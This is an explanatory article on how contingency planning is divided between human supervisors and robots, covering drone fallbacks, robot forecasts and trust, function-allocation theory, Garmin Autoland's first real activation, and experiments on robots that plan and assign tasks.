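# Who should hold the contingency plan in a human-robot team, and how far a supervisor should trust the robot's forecasts

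## What does it mean to hold a contingency plan?

A human-robot team consists of one or more people and one or more robots that depend on one another to reach a common goal. Such teams search underground tunnels, inspect offshore platforms and survey sites from the air. In many of these teams, one person, the supervisor, oversees one or more robots and can intervene without steering them continuously. For contingency planning, a person or a machine has to decide what the team will do if the main plan fails, notice when it has failed, and act.

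Researchers use the word "team" loosely. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 53 experimental papers on human-AI teams into five kinds. One experiment paired a person with a face-recognition system to control entry to a building, while another put two people and an AI on an aerial photography mission, so a finding from one kind of team may not transfer to another. Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, list three ways people and robots work together: shared decision-making, independent work on separate tasks, and supervisory control, in which people oversee the robots and intervene. Contingency plans matter especially under supervisory control, because the supervisor is often looking at something else when a problem starts.

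The final of the Subterranean Challenge, a competition that the US defence research agency DARPA concluded in 2021, gives an idea of the load on a human supervisor. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022) reports that each team had 60 minutes to find up to 40 objects along an underground course, and that the rules allowed only one person per team to direct the robots. Rock and bends in the tunnels blocked the radio signal, so that person could not count on reaching a robot when it got stuck.

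### A drone that flies home

A contingency is an event that stops the main plan from working, such as a lost radio link or a blocked route. A contingency plan is what the team will do if that event occurs, whether the team decides this beforehand or on the spot. The plan's trigger is the condition that starts it. A fallback is the safe default action a machine takes when it cannot continue, such as stopping or returning to base. Some contingency plans consist only of a fallback, while others are more ambitious, such as trying a second staircase when rubble blocks the first.

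A camera drone has all of these parts. Before take-off, the pilot of a DJI Matrice 4 chooses a "Signal Lost Action" in the control app. If the pilot has chosen return-to-home and the link to the remote controller drops, the aircraft starts back without further instruction. According to the user manual (DJI, 2025), in good light the aircraft brakes, hovers, turns towards its home point, computes a route around obstacles and flies it. If the light is too poor for its cameras and the aircraft is more than 50 metres from home, it first flies backwards along the last 50 metres of its outbound path. It then climbs, if necessary, to an altitude the pilot set in advance and flies straight home.

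Even this simple plan needs an exact trigger, because radio signals often cut out briefly. On older models, according to a guide in DJI's online store, the return begins after 3 seconds without a signal from the remote controller, or after 20 seconds if the pilot is flying over Wi-Fi. Pilots can also set those models to hover or to land on the spot, so the same contingency can have several plans. Team MARBLE, another finalist in the Subterranean Challenge, gave its ground robots nearly the opposite plan. According to *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023), robots that lost contact continued the mission and used radio links when they became available. This makes sense underground, where a robot that turned back at every gap in coverage would explore very little. During the 60-minute final, the supervisor made only five low-level interventions.

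European drone guidance also limits contingency plans to the period before an operation is out of control. *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), reserves contingency procedures for abnormal situations, in which the flight cannot continue under standard procedures but nobody is in immediate danger. If contingency procedures cannot handle the situation, the operation counts as out of control and the crew turns to emergency procedures.

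### Five jobs

Holding a contingency plan is easier to reason about as five jobs, each of which can have a different holder, than as a single role that belongs to either the person or the machine. With the drone, these jobs are already divided, and the division is different for a lost link than for a low battery.

| Job | What the holder does | Lost radio link | Low battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the plan | Settles what the team will do in which event | DJI's engineers supply the options; the pilot picks one | Mostly DJI's engineers |
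| Spotting the trigger | Notices that the event has occurred | Aircraft | Aircraft |
| Choosing the response | Commits the team to a course of action | Pilot, before take-off | Pilot, during a countdown; the aircraft if the pilot does nothing |
| Carrying it out | Performs the action | Aircraft | Aircraft |
| Answering for the result | Bears responsibility afterwards | Pilot | Pilot |

As the battery runs down, the decision about what to do can pass from the pilot to the aircraft within one flight. When the remaining charge is only enough to reach home, the app displays a warning and starts a countdown (ten seconds on the older models). The pilot can confirm or cancel the return, and if they do neither, the aircraft turns back. A pilot who cancels keeps control until the charge is only enough for a descent. The aircraft then lands, and the pilot can't cancel the landing but can still nudge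 the aircraft sideways and adjust its descent speed.

Responsibility stays with the human even when the robot takes over the other jobs. The eCFR's *Remote pilot in command* (2016), a section of the US federal regulations on small drones, makes the remote pilot directly responsible for the operation and the final authority over it. The pilot must also ensure that the drone will pose no undue hazard if control is lost "for any reason". The pilot is therefore responsible for a return flight even if the aircraft triggered, routed and flew it. Hastie, Robb and colleagues (2019), who study robots for inspecting offshore energy platforms, similarly expect that supervisors there will have to judge from a distance whether plans are appropriate in a fast-moving situation, and be accountable for the outcome.

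Designers can also give nearly all the work to the machine. Chakraborti, Kambhampati and colleagues (2017), in *AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming*, imagine a search-and-rescue robot that finds a heavy object blocking the entrance to a hallway. The robot uses its model of its human partner's goals and lifting ability to work out that it should interrupt its own task and clear the way. It spots the contingency, then writes, chooses and carries out a plan before the partner has done anything. The requirements that Mavridou and colleagues collected from standards and research papers tend to divide the work between human and robot. In their examples, a robot that fails enters a safe mode or alerts the human, and the human authorises the restart.

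One practical reason to keep the jobs apart is that one can fail while the others work. *CERBERUS* (2022) recounts a run from an earlier round of the DARPA competition in which a software bug issued the command to return home too often, even when the robot had orders to keep exploring. The plan was reasonable and the robot could walk well, but the trigger was faulty. Triggering the plan was the machine's job, and its failure forced the supervisor to take on another. From about minute 38 the supervisor had to intervene more and more, and at minute 54 gave up on autonomous exploration and steered the robot by hand from waypoint to waypoint.

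### The inspection example

An invented example lets us put numbers on these choices. A ground robot is inspecting a damaged building, and its supervisor is watching six such robots. If the supervisor divides attention evenly, each robot gets ten minutes per hour. Finishing the inspection scores 10 points, turning back scores 0, and losing the robot, whether crushed or stuck beyond recovery, scores −20. Partway through, the robot reaches a corridor full of rubble, and someone has to decide whether it goes on.

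Let *p* be the chance that the robot finishes the inspection if it continues. The average score from continuing is then

10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 30*p* − 20.

Continuing is better than turning back when this figure is above zero, which happens when *p* is above the break-even chance of success, 20/(10 + 20), or about 67%. With an 80% chance of success, the robot gains 4 points on average by continuing. With a 60% chance, it loses 2 on average, so it should turn back even though it would probably have succeeded.

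The threshold depends only on the value of success, *V*, and the cost of losing the robot, *C*. The robot should continue if its chance of success is above *C*/(*V* + *C*). If success is worth 10 points, a cheap robot whose loss costs 5 should continue at anything above 33%, while one that carries the team's only gas sensor, and whose loss costs 40, needs 80%. Sensors can't supply these values, so whoever writes the plan has to assign a value to the robot and to the inspection, or accept the values the manufacturer has built in.

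The example assumes that the robot can retreat without risk or loss, although a robot can also get stuck on its way out, and it leaves out the value of the supervisor's time. Accounting for either would change the threshold but not the method of finding it.

### Forecasts, trust and reliance

Nobody in the example knows *p*, but the supervisor may have a forecast, which is the robot's own estimate of how a task will turn out, usually a chance of success or a time to finish. A robot might report an 80% chance of completing the inspection. Some robots use words instead of percentages. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), the robot ran 100 simulations of each navigation task and converted the results into one of five grades of confidence, from "very bad" to "very good".

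Forecasts can be judged separately on their calibration and their discrimination. They are well calibrated if the stated chances match how often tasks succeed. For example, if the robot gives each of 100 inspections a 70% chance of success, about 70 of them succeed. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate the tasks that succeed from those that fail, regardless of the forecasts' average level.

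Suppose the team must inspect 100 damaged buildings, and inspections succeed 90% of the time in the 50 sturdy ones and 50% of the time in the 50 shaky ones. A robot that forecasts a 70% chance of success for every building is well calibrated, since about 70 of the 100 inspections would succeed, but it has no discrimination, because it gives both kinds of building the same number. Another robot forecasts 60% for the sturdy buildings and 20% for the shaky ones. Its forecasts are all 30 points too low, but it always gives sturdy buildings a higher number than shaky ones.

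The robot that reports 60% and 20% gives pessimistic forecasts, which are consistently below the true chance of success but still rank the tasks correctly. The flat 70% is an unreliable forecast, which gives little or no information about which tasks will succeed. A supervisor who applies the 67% threshold to the pessimistic forecasts sends the robot into no building and gives up an average of 7 points on each sturdy one. With the flat 70%, the supervisor sends the robot into every building and loses an average of 5 points on each shaky one.

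What the supervisor does with a forecast depends partly on trust. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude of expecting an agent to help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Questionnaires can measure this attitude. Hastie and colleagues asked volunteers how often a robot assistant would make errors. The median answer was 10% of the time among those who had first worked with little control over the robot, and 20% among those who had started with more control.

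Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the machine reports or letting it carry on. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), a supervisor watched a robot pick objects from grocery shelves and could either let it try or take over with a joystick. Someone who leaves the robot alone in 15 of 20 attempts has relied on it 75% of the time, regardless of how much trust they report on a questionnaire. Lee and See point out that operators may trust a system and still not use it, because they lack the time to engage it or because doing so takes more effort than it saves.

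In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named two ways that reliance on a machine can go wrong. Misuse is relying on the machine when it is wrong. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse is failing to rely on the machine when it is right, as when operators in paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. In the inspection example, sending the robot into a shaky building because it wrongly reports 90% is misuse and loses 5 points on average. Recalling it from a sturdy building despite a correct report of 90% is disuse and loses 7.

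### When the forecast is the trigger

Who should hold the plan and how far to trust the robot's forecasts are often studied separately, but the two questions are connected because a forecast often triggers the plan. The drone's low-battery return, for example, starts when the aircraft estimates that it has only just enough charge to get home. But according to DJI's manual, differences in wind speed prevent an accurate calculation of the power needed when the return altitude is far from the current one.

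Researchers have built the same link into ground robots. *Human-Robot Interaction via a Joint-Initiative Supervised Autonomy (JISA) Framework* (2021) describes an earlier design in which a robot lowers its autonomy and relies more on its operator whenever it becomes less confident that it can do the task accurately. The algorithm in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (2023) recomputes a robot's confidence partway through a task when events differ enough from the robot's predictions. Its developers hope operators will use the updated confidence to decide whether to leave the robot alone or take control. At the time of the paper, they had tested the algorithm on a delivery task, but not yet with human operators.

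When a forecast triggers the contingency plan, an error in the forecast becomes an error in the plan. A robot whose forecasts are too pessimistic triggers its plan too often. Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a common cause of disuse, so after enough of them a supervisor may ignore a valid alarm. The damage from a forecast error depends on who chooses the response. Suppose the inspection robot reports 50% when its true chance is 80%. If the robot chooses, it turns back and the team loses 4 points on average, and the other five robots will do the same if they run the same software. If the supervisor chooses, they can catch the mistake, provided they have some reason to think this robot's 50% means 80% and are looking at the right screen when the number appears.

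## What are the ways to divide contingency planning between people and machines?

People and machines can divide contingency planning in four main ways. A person can make the plan when trouble comes, or people can write rules beforehand and leave the machine to carry them out. The machine can also work out a new plan on the spot, or propose one for a person to approve or veto. Many teams combine these methods, because a robot that has lost its radio link can't ask anyone for approval, while one with a jammed wheel may be able to wait hours for a person to decide.

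### A person makes the plan

NASA's Mars rover Curiosity carries out a fallback on its own but leaves difficult contingencies to engineers on Earth. When it detects certain irregularities, it enters a "safe mode" in which it keeps its battery charged, stays in contact with the control centre and waits while the engineers assess the situation and construct a new plan (Zilberstein, *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*, 2015).

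This works on Mars because the rover can usually wait. Zilberstein calls a machine's state "live" if the machine can still reach its goal, with human help if necessary, and a "dead end" if even human help would not be enough. A rover in safe mode is in a live state, while one with a flat battery it can no longer charge is in a dead end. A car on a road has much less time. Zilberstein cites research on drivers who failed to slow down enough for a curve unless they had looked across it about 5 to 8 seconds beforehand. A car that hands over control three seconds before the curve therefore benefits little from a human planner.

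Even a qualified person at the controls can fail to make a good plan, typically by responding too late or not understanding the situation well enough. In 2009, iced-over sensors gave the pilots of Air France flight 447 false information, and the aircraft crashed. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) attributes the crash to the pilots' lack of the knowledge and expertise needed to cope with that uncertainty.

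### People write the rules in advance

A camera drone that flies home when it loses its radio link follows rules that its engineers and pilot set before take-off. In flight, it only has to compare its sensor readings with the trigger condition. Nobody has to make a decision during the contingency, so the response can begin within seconds.

Cummings argues that rule-based tasks suit automation best when uncertainty is low and sensors are reliable. Nuclear reactors are highly automated partly because engineers understand the physics well and can measure the plant's state accurately. Route planning also follows rules, but it is less suitable because an accident or storm missing from the planner's data can block the route it chooses.

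Prewritten rules typically fail when the machine correctly carries out a response that doesn't fit the situation. Suppose the inspection robot has the rule "if the corridor is blocked, go back the way you came". That rule is no use if the ceiling has also come down behind the robot. Designers could add a rule for that case, but ten events that can each happen or not happen produce 1,024 combinations, and nobody will write a response for each. A faulty sensor can also trigger the wrong rule, which the machine will follow as consistently as the right one.

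### The machine makes a new plan

Garmin Autoland is an emergency system that lands a small aircraft when the pilot can't. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can engage automatically when it determines that the pilot is unable to fly. According to Epic Aircraft, a manufacturer that offers the system, Autoland then chooses an airport based on distance, runway length, fuel range and other factors, and flies there. People wrote the criteria in advance, but the aircraft works out the destination and route during the flight.

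More than 2,500 aircraft had Garmin Autoland by October 2026, but *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded activation in a real emergency. *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (AIN, 2025) describes that flight, over Colorado on 20 December 2025. The aircraft was climbing through 23,000 feet with two pilots and no passengers when it rapidly lost cabin pressure. The pilots put on their oxygen masks. Autoland engaged automatically, chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport and landed the aircraft there safely.

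On the way, the system announced "pilot incapacitation" over the radio, according to King Air Magazine, although both pilots were able to fly. The trigger was the cabin air pressure, which does not directly indicate whether the pilots are breathing from masks. FLYING Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test* reports that, after some confusion, the pilots decided to monitor the system rather than disengage it, because flying conditions were complex. The aircraft's operator called this a "conservative judgment", according to AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*.

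The flight shows that a machine that makes its own plans can go wrong by basing a sensible plan on a false assumption about the situation. The mistake did no harm here because landing at a nearby airport was also reasonable with two conscious pilots aboard, and they could have taken over if it hadn't been. We can't tell from a single activation how often such plans will fail.

### Planning for failures before they happen

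A machine that replans only after a failure may already have lost time it could have saved. Suppose a robot has two ten-minute tasks. One fails 20% of the time, and a technician then needs 15 minutes to fix the problem. If both tasks succeed, the robot finishes in 20 minutes in either order, so a scheduler that ignores failures rates both orders equally.

The order matters when the risky task fails. If the robot does that task last, everyone waits for the repair, and the average completion time is 20 + 0.2 × 15 = 23 minutes. If the robot does it first, the technician can make the repair while the robot does the other task. With a failure, the work then ends at minute 25, so the average is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 25 = 21 minutes.

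Dhanaraj, Nemlekar and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Contingency-Aware Task Allocation and Scheduling in Multi-Robot Multi-Human Cells*, built a scheduler that looks for such savings in factories where people and robots assemble complex products. It tries to minimise the average time until the team has finished every task. Engineers give it the tasks, the order in which they have to happen, how long each worker takes and how likely each task is to fail. The scheduler then works as follows:

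1. It assumes the most likely outcome for each task, which is usually success, and computes the fastest schedule it can find.
2. It picks a failure that could occur during that schedule, giving priority to likely ones.
3. It computes up to three new schedules for that failure, which respectively recover from it, reduce its effects and prevent it.
4. It adds these schedules to a tree of possible decisions and outcomes, updates the average completion time of each decision, and returns to step 2 until it has used up its computing budget.
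5. It assigns the next tasks according to the decision with the lowest average completion time.

Dhanaraj and colleagues illustrate step 3 with a robot that may miss the slot when inserting a battery because the slot's exact position is uncertain. To recover, the robot can wait for a mobile robot to take a detailed image and then try again. To reduce the effects of a failure, the scheduler can move the task to a time when the mobile robot is likely to be free. To prevent the failure, the scheduler can assign the task to a station with a close-up camera.

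The update in step 4 uses the formula

*C*(*s*) = min over *a* of [Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) *C*(*s*′) / Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′)].

Here *s* is the current situation, *a* is a possible assignment of tasks, and *s*′ is a situation that could result. *T* is the probability of that result, and *C* is the completion time. The formula averages the completion times of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities, and picks the assignment with the lowest average. It divides by the sum of the probabilities because the search may have examined only some of the results. Averaging is important because the scheduler computes the preventive and effect-reducing schedules as if it knew about the failure from the start, so a schedule that is excellent if the battery insertion fails may be wasteful if it succeeds.

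In simulations, planning ahead for failures helped less when the team could do other work during a repair. In one set of tests with four robots and one human, four of the assembly tasks had a 10–20% chance of failing. Each failure disabled a robot until the human reset it. For one or two products, planning ahead reduced the average completion time by up to about 10–13%. The best schedules gave the human some of the failure-prone tasks, but not so many that the human became a bottleneck. With three products, a scheduler that only reacted to failures did just as well, because the rest of the team could work on another product during the reset.

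In another set of tests, the team discovered failures only at a quality check and then had to take the product apart. The scheduler ran the checks as early as possible so that other team members could work on different products during any rework. Dhanaraj and colleagues reported an overall improvement of 8–15%. Preventing failures helped more when each failure disabled a robot, and reducing their effects helped more when failures led to a lot of rework. Leaving out the more useful method increased completion times by 5.6% in the disabled-robot tests and 6.8% in the rework tests.

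These results come only from simulations, in which workers could switch tasks instantly and without penalty. Since switching takes time in a real factory, planning ahead might remain useful there even with three products. But the scheduler is practical only for small and medium-sized problems. For a problem with about ten jobs and ten machines, computing a single schedule would take more than an hour, and the search has to compute dozens of them.

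People still have to identify which tasks can fail, estimate the probabilities, and write a repair procedure for each kind of failure. The scheduler can fit a known repair into the day's work, but it can't create one for a failure that nobody listed.

### The machine proposes and a person decides

*Contingency Management with Human Autonomy Teaming* (2018) describes a tool that NASA researchers designed for ground staff who help airline pilots when an aircraft has to divert, for example because of bad weather or a medical emergency. The software recommends airports and shows the reasons for its ratings, including how much weight it gives each factor. The staff can change the weights or ask for ratings of other airports.

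The operator's role depends on a "working agreement" that the team makes beforehand. The software rates each solution on measures such as risk, delay and fuel, and compares the ratings with thresholds that the user has set. Depending on the result, it does one of four things:

- Auto: it carries out the solution and informs the operator.
- Veto: it carries out the solution unless the operator intervenes.
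- Select: it offers several options and the operator picks one.
- Manual: it leaves the task to the operator.

Participants who tried the tool rated how much they liked the table of recommendations and the adjustable weights, and both averaged 8.33 out of 9. The weights averaged 7.83 for improving the software's ability to handle unusual situations. These ratings don't show whether participants chose better airports with the tool.

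Requiring consent and allowing a veto have opposite effects when the supervisor doesn't respond. If the supervisor is watching another robot, an inspection robot that needs consent to cross the rubble waits. If the supervisor has only a veto, the robot crosses when the countdown ends. Consent is therefore better when waiting is safe, and a veto is better when waiting is dangerous. The drone that turns home on low battery gives its pilot a veto because, if it hovered until someone approved the return, it might no longer have enough charge to get home.

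With either method, the typical failure is that the person accepts the proposal without judging it. *Requirements for effective function allocation* (Feigh and Pritchett, 2014) describes pilots who felt pushed into relying on an emergency alert or decision aid because they didn't have time to think the problem through themselves. A system can formally leave a decision to a person who is too busy or has too little information to make it. This is more likely when several robots request decisions at once.

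### Theories of dividing the work

Researchers call the division of work between people and machines "function allocation". An early approach was to compare their abilities. In 1951, a committee of the US National Research Council drew up what became known as Fitts' list, which Cummings reproduces. According to the list, machines are better at speed, power and consistent repetition, and people are better at judgement, coping with variation and reasoning from particular cases to general conclusions. By this reasoning, a machine should monitor the battery and a person should decide how to respond to a strange noise.

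One problem with such lists is that engineers can use them to automate as much as possible and leave the rest to the human. Feigh and Pritchett point out that the human must then monitor the machine and take over in conditions it can't handle. According to Cummings, people find it very difficult to sustain their attention for more than 20 to 30 minutes, and a robot may run for much longer than that before anything goes wrong.

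Other researchers describe automation as a matter of degree. On a widely used ten-level scale, the computer offers no help at level 1. At level 5 it acts if the human approves, at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto, and at level 10 it ignores the human. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) applies such levels separately to four stages of work: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. NASA's diversion tool, for example, gathers and analyses information largely by itself, but its level of automation for decisions changes with the risk.

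These stages cover most of the jobs in contingency planning. Spotting the trigger involves gathering and analysing information, choosing the response is a decision, and carrying it out is an action. But the stages don't include answering for the result, so two teams can have the same levels of automation and differ in who takes the blame.

Feigh and Pritchett do include responsibility. They don't look for a single best division of work, but set out five requirements that any division should meet:

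- Each person or machine can do every job it receives.
- Each can do all of its jobs together under realistic conditions.
- The division doesn't create an unreasonable amount of coordination.
- It suits the way the work and its environment change over time.
- Designers choose it deliberately, preferably before they build the technology.

A supervisor who can rescue any one of six robots meets the first requirement, but the arrangement may still fail the second if three of them tend to get stuck in the same minute.

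When a machine acts but a person is responsible for the outcome, the person has to monitor the machine. If they can't tell whether it is right, they have little choice but to trust it. Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya (2015) simulated the extra work that monitoring creates in *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation*. Their simulation had one air traffic controller guiding three aircraft towards Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. They combined five ways of assigning tasks with five ways of assigning responsibility, for a total of 25 arrangements. Whenever one party did a task for which another was responsible, the software added a monitoring action for the responsible party.

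The total work for pilots and controllers depended more on who was responsible for the tasks than on who did them. For the inspection team, this suggests that giving a robot more of the planning will save less work than expected if the supervisor still has to answer for its plans. However, the simulation isn't evidence that people would do the monitoring, because the researchers programmed it to happen. The simulated pilots and controller also acted instantly and without mistakes.

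Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) argue in *Coactive Design* that designers should start with interdependence, the ways people and machines rely on each other during shared work, rather than with dividing up tasks. One of their examples is a blind person with a guide dog. The person relies on the dog to find a safe path, which creates a new need to be able to tell the dog where to go. A list that assigned "navigation" to the dog would leave out the person's role in directing it.

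Johnson and colleagues distinguish "hard" dependencies, without which the team can't do the work, from "soft" ones, which offer a chance to do it better. The inspection robot may be able to cross the rubble alone, but it would still benefit if its supervisor had seen through another robot's camera that the floor was weak. To support both kinds, the robot needs to be observable, so that the supervisor can see its condition and why it has stopped; predictable, so that the supervisor knows what it will do next; and directable, so that the supervisor can send it down another corridor without steering it.

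The landing of US Airways flight 1549 on the Hudson River in 2009 is an example of interdependence between human and machine. Cummings describes how the captain decided to land on the water because the aircraft had lost its engines and he judged the nearby airports a worse option. The plan's success also depended on the aircraft's control system computing the ideal gliding speed and adjusting the pitch, which is difficult for pilots to do by hand.

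Interdependent teams still need to decide who holds each job, since somebody has to choose when the supervisor and robot disagree. Interdependence helps explain why the same division of jobs can work well with one interface and badly with another. Johnson and colleagues illustrate their method with their own results in a 26-team robotics competition. Competition results are weak evidence for a design method because teams also differ in skill, software and resources.

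### When the supervisor may be late

Combining prewritten rules with human judgement can be useful, as a numerical example shows. Suppose water is rising around the inspection robot, which has one minute to take an escape route. A prewritten rule picks the right route 90% of the time. The supervisor picks the right route 97% of the time but responds in time in only 80% of cases, and a late response fails.

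| Arrangement | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 0.80 × 0.97 | 77.6% |
| Script alone | 0.90 | 90% |
| Script by default, with human override when there is time | 0.80 × 0.97 + 0.20 × 0.90 | 95.6% |

The supervisor plans better than the script but performs worst alone, because late responses do more harm than the script's mistakes. Using both works best because the script takes over whenever the supervisor is late.

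This result depends on four assumptions. The script has to be right 90% of the time whether or not the supervisor is late. It also has to give the supervisor a chance to override it, either by waiting until the last moment or by starting with something the supervisor can reverse. Supervisors who are late must not interfere with the script. The calculation also treats all wrong routes as equally bad.

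If *t* is the chance that the supervisor is in time to override the script, *h* is the supervisor's accuracy and *s* is the script's accuracy, the combination succeeds with probability *th* + (1 − *t*)*s*. This is higher than *s* only if the supervisor is more accurate than the script. Being in time more often increases the override's effect, whether good or bad. If time pressure cuts the supervisor's accuracy from 97% to 85%, the combination succeeds only 86% of the time. The script alone would succeed more often, so the team would do better to prohibit overrides.

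A supervisor may also review the script's choice instead of choosing from scratch. The supervisor can then correct wrong choices but can also spoil right ones. Since the script makes nine right choices for every wrong one, a supervisor who spoils 5% of the right choices has to correct more than 45% of the wrong ones for the review to be worthwhile.

Supervisors who override the script late can also ruin its response. If half of them do, the combination's success rate falls to 0.776 + 0.20 × 0.5 × 0.90 = 86.6%.

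The assumption about the script's accuracy is the easiest to overlook, but fast-moving emergencies may be hard for scripts as well as for people. Suppose the script is right in only 60% of the cases in which the supervisor is late. It must then be right in 97.5% of the other cases to be right 90% of the time overall. The combination succeeds 0.776 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 89.6% of the time, slightly less than the script alone, because the supervisor overrides the script in the cases the script handles best.

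Designers can also try to give the supervisor more time. Zilberstein calls a system "strong" if it plans for possible human help and always stays in a safe state, even when the human is slow or makes a mistake. It might block commands that lead to a dead end, or wait in a way that gives the human longer to respond. If the robot could climb onto a ledge and wait, and the supervisor then responded in time in 95% of cases, the human alone would succeed about 92% of the time, more often than the script alone. The combination would improve much less, from 95.6% to about 97%, because the script already covers most of the late responses.

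### Trade-offs

Success rates leave out some effects that appear only over months or years, such as loss of skill. Cummings argues that people become experts by using their knowledge under widely varying conditions, so a pilot who has handled many system failures is more of an expert than one who has flown the same number of hours without any. If a machine handles every routine failure, the supervisor therefore loses practice for the unusual ones.

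The table below compares typical versions of the four arrangements. Its entries are tendencies that follow from how each arrangement works, and experiments have tested only some of them. Human factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning caution that models of automation levels may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

| | A person makes the plan | People write rules in advance | The machine makes a new plan | The machine proposes and a person decides |
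|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow, and depends on when the person is free | Very fast | Fast for small problems, but can be slow for large ones | Limited by the person if consent is necessary, or by the countdown if there is a veto |
| Supervisor's workload | Rises sharply when something goes wrong | Mostly before the mission | Mostly monitoring | One decision for each proposal |
| Supervisor's awareness | Good if they were already following the robot, poor if it calls them suddenly | Often low, but the robot's behaviour is predictable | Low unless the machine explains its plan | Good if they examine the reasons, poor if they simply approve |
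| Loss of skill | Low, because people keep practising | High for the events that the rules cover | High, because people rarely plan | Moderate, because people judge plans but rarely make them |
| Response to the unforeseen | Best, if the person has expertise and time | Worst, because no rule applies | Can combine known actions in new ways, but may misread the situation | Good if the person notices what the machine has missed |
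| Accountability | Clear, because the person who decides can also answer for the result | Divided between those who wrote the rules and those who use them | Difficult, because a person may answer for a plan they didn't make | Clear on paper, but doubtful if the person had no time to judge |

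## What happened in experiments when planning moved to the machine?

When experimenters gave planning to a machine, teams generally worked faster and participants generally preferred it, but they could lose track of what their team was doing. In the experiment that came closest to a real contingency, most participants resisted a robot that was correctly carrying out a plan they had rehearsed. These studies date from 2010 to 2018, so the robots are outdated, but the results are still evidence about people.

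### Faster work

*Plan or not* (2014) compared two simulated search-and-rescue robots, one of which could plan its own route. Nineteen students each worked with one of the robots for 20 minutes. They had to report the number of casualties in as many of an office building's 16 rooms as possible, while solving visual puzzles that stood in for a rescue worker's other duties. One minute into the mission, the experimenters told the student which doors might be blocked. The robot didn't have this information, so the student had a reason to correct its plan.

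After each step, both robots beeped and showed a list of possible actions. The robot with a planner highlighted its own choice and carried it out if the student did not respond within 10 seconds. The other robot waited until the student chose.

Teams with the planner reported more rooms, and their students did better on the puzzles. Students spent about 43% of their time on the robot with the planner and about 60% without it. From these shares, the researchers estimated that one person could manage 2.30 robots with a planner but only 1.66 without one. However, the two groups rated their mental workload almost the same.

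Some of the planning robot's advantage came from not waiting for its partner. The robot without a planner lost time whenever its partner was busy with a puzzle, and its teams reported no more rooms than the planning robot did alone. The experiment therefore measures the effect of continuing to work as well as the effect of planning.

The students left more steps to the planner as the mission went on, then began to intervene more towards the end. This reliance did no harm because the planner was accurate apart from the blocked doors. The researchers left testing inaccurate planners for later work, so the experiment doesn't show whether students would have noticed a bad plan.

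Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues measured the time savings with a real robot in *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*. Each of 24 participants worked with a PR2 research robot, which could only fetch parts, and a human assistant played by an experimenter. The team had to fetch and build eight Lego kits. Only one team member at a time could use each of the two fetching stations, and the team had to finish each kit within 10 minutes of starting to fetch it.

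Every participant did the work three times. The robot always decided the order of the tasks, but control over assigning them changed each time.

| Who assigned the tasks | Time to plan | Time to assemble | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | 315 s | 582 s | 897 s |
| Participant chose their own tasks, robot assigned the rest | 108 s | 564 s | 672 s |
| Robot | 30 s | 520 s | 550 s |

Letting the robot assign everything saved an average of 347 seconds. Of these, 285 came from faster planning and only 62 from faster assembly. Participants wrote their assignments on paper and made each kind of plan only once, so practice or better tools would probably narrow the gap.

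Nothing had gone wrong when the participants made these plans, so the experiment tested planning in general rather than contingency planning. Planning time would matter more in an emergency, when a supervisor may not have five minutes.

### Why people gave up control

Participants in an experiment by Gombolay and colleagues were most willing to work again with a robot that assigned all the tasks, and least willing if they had to assign all the tasks themselves. The researchers had expected them to prefer sharing control with the robot. One participant found planning for three team members "a headache". But another, who preferred to do the planning, wrote, "There is something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers." Some suggested letting the robot assign the tasks and allowing people to override it.

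Although participants liked the robot as a planner, they were reluctant to pass work to it. When they chose their own tasks, they took on about 12% more work than the robot would have given them. In a second experiment, participants did the same job with a human in the robot's place and took on about 11% less work than under full automatic planning. The experimenters had made the human work at the robot's pace, so the difference was not due to the human being faster.

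The participants were students and young professionals who had no reason to fear losing their jobs to the robot, and each spent only 90 minutes on the experiment. A factory worker who has to follow a robot's assignments for years may feel differently.

People also rated the robot more favourably when it kept them busy. In *Computational design of mixed-initiative human–robot teaming that considers human factors*, Gombolay, Bair and colleagues (2017) varied the workload of 18 participants while keeping the team's total time roughly constant. When the robot both kept participants busy and gave them the kind of task they preferred, they felt more strongly that the team had worked as fast as possible, although it had not worked any faster. A supervisor's impression that a machine plans efficiently is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how long the team takes.

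### What people lost track of

In another experiment, Gombolay and colleagues tested how well people knew what their team was doing. The 20 participants did the same Lego task, but each experienced only one of the three ways of assigning work. Participants had three minutes to study the schedule before the team began. After about 200 seconds of work, the experimenters stopped the team without warning and asked the participant what each member was doing, had done and would do next.

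Each task that a participant wrongly listed or left out counted as one error. If the robot was fetching kit B and the participant answered "kit E", that counted as two. Participants made an average of 2.13 errors about the team's current tasks when the robot had assigned everything, and 0.67 when they had shared the planning. Those who had assigned everything themselves made 1.00, which was not reliably different from either. When recalling everything the team had done so far, participants made 7.88 errors if the robot had planned and 3.38 if they had planned themselves.

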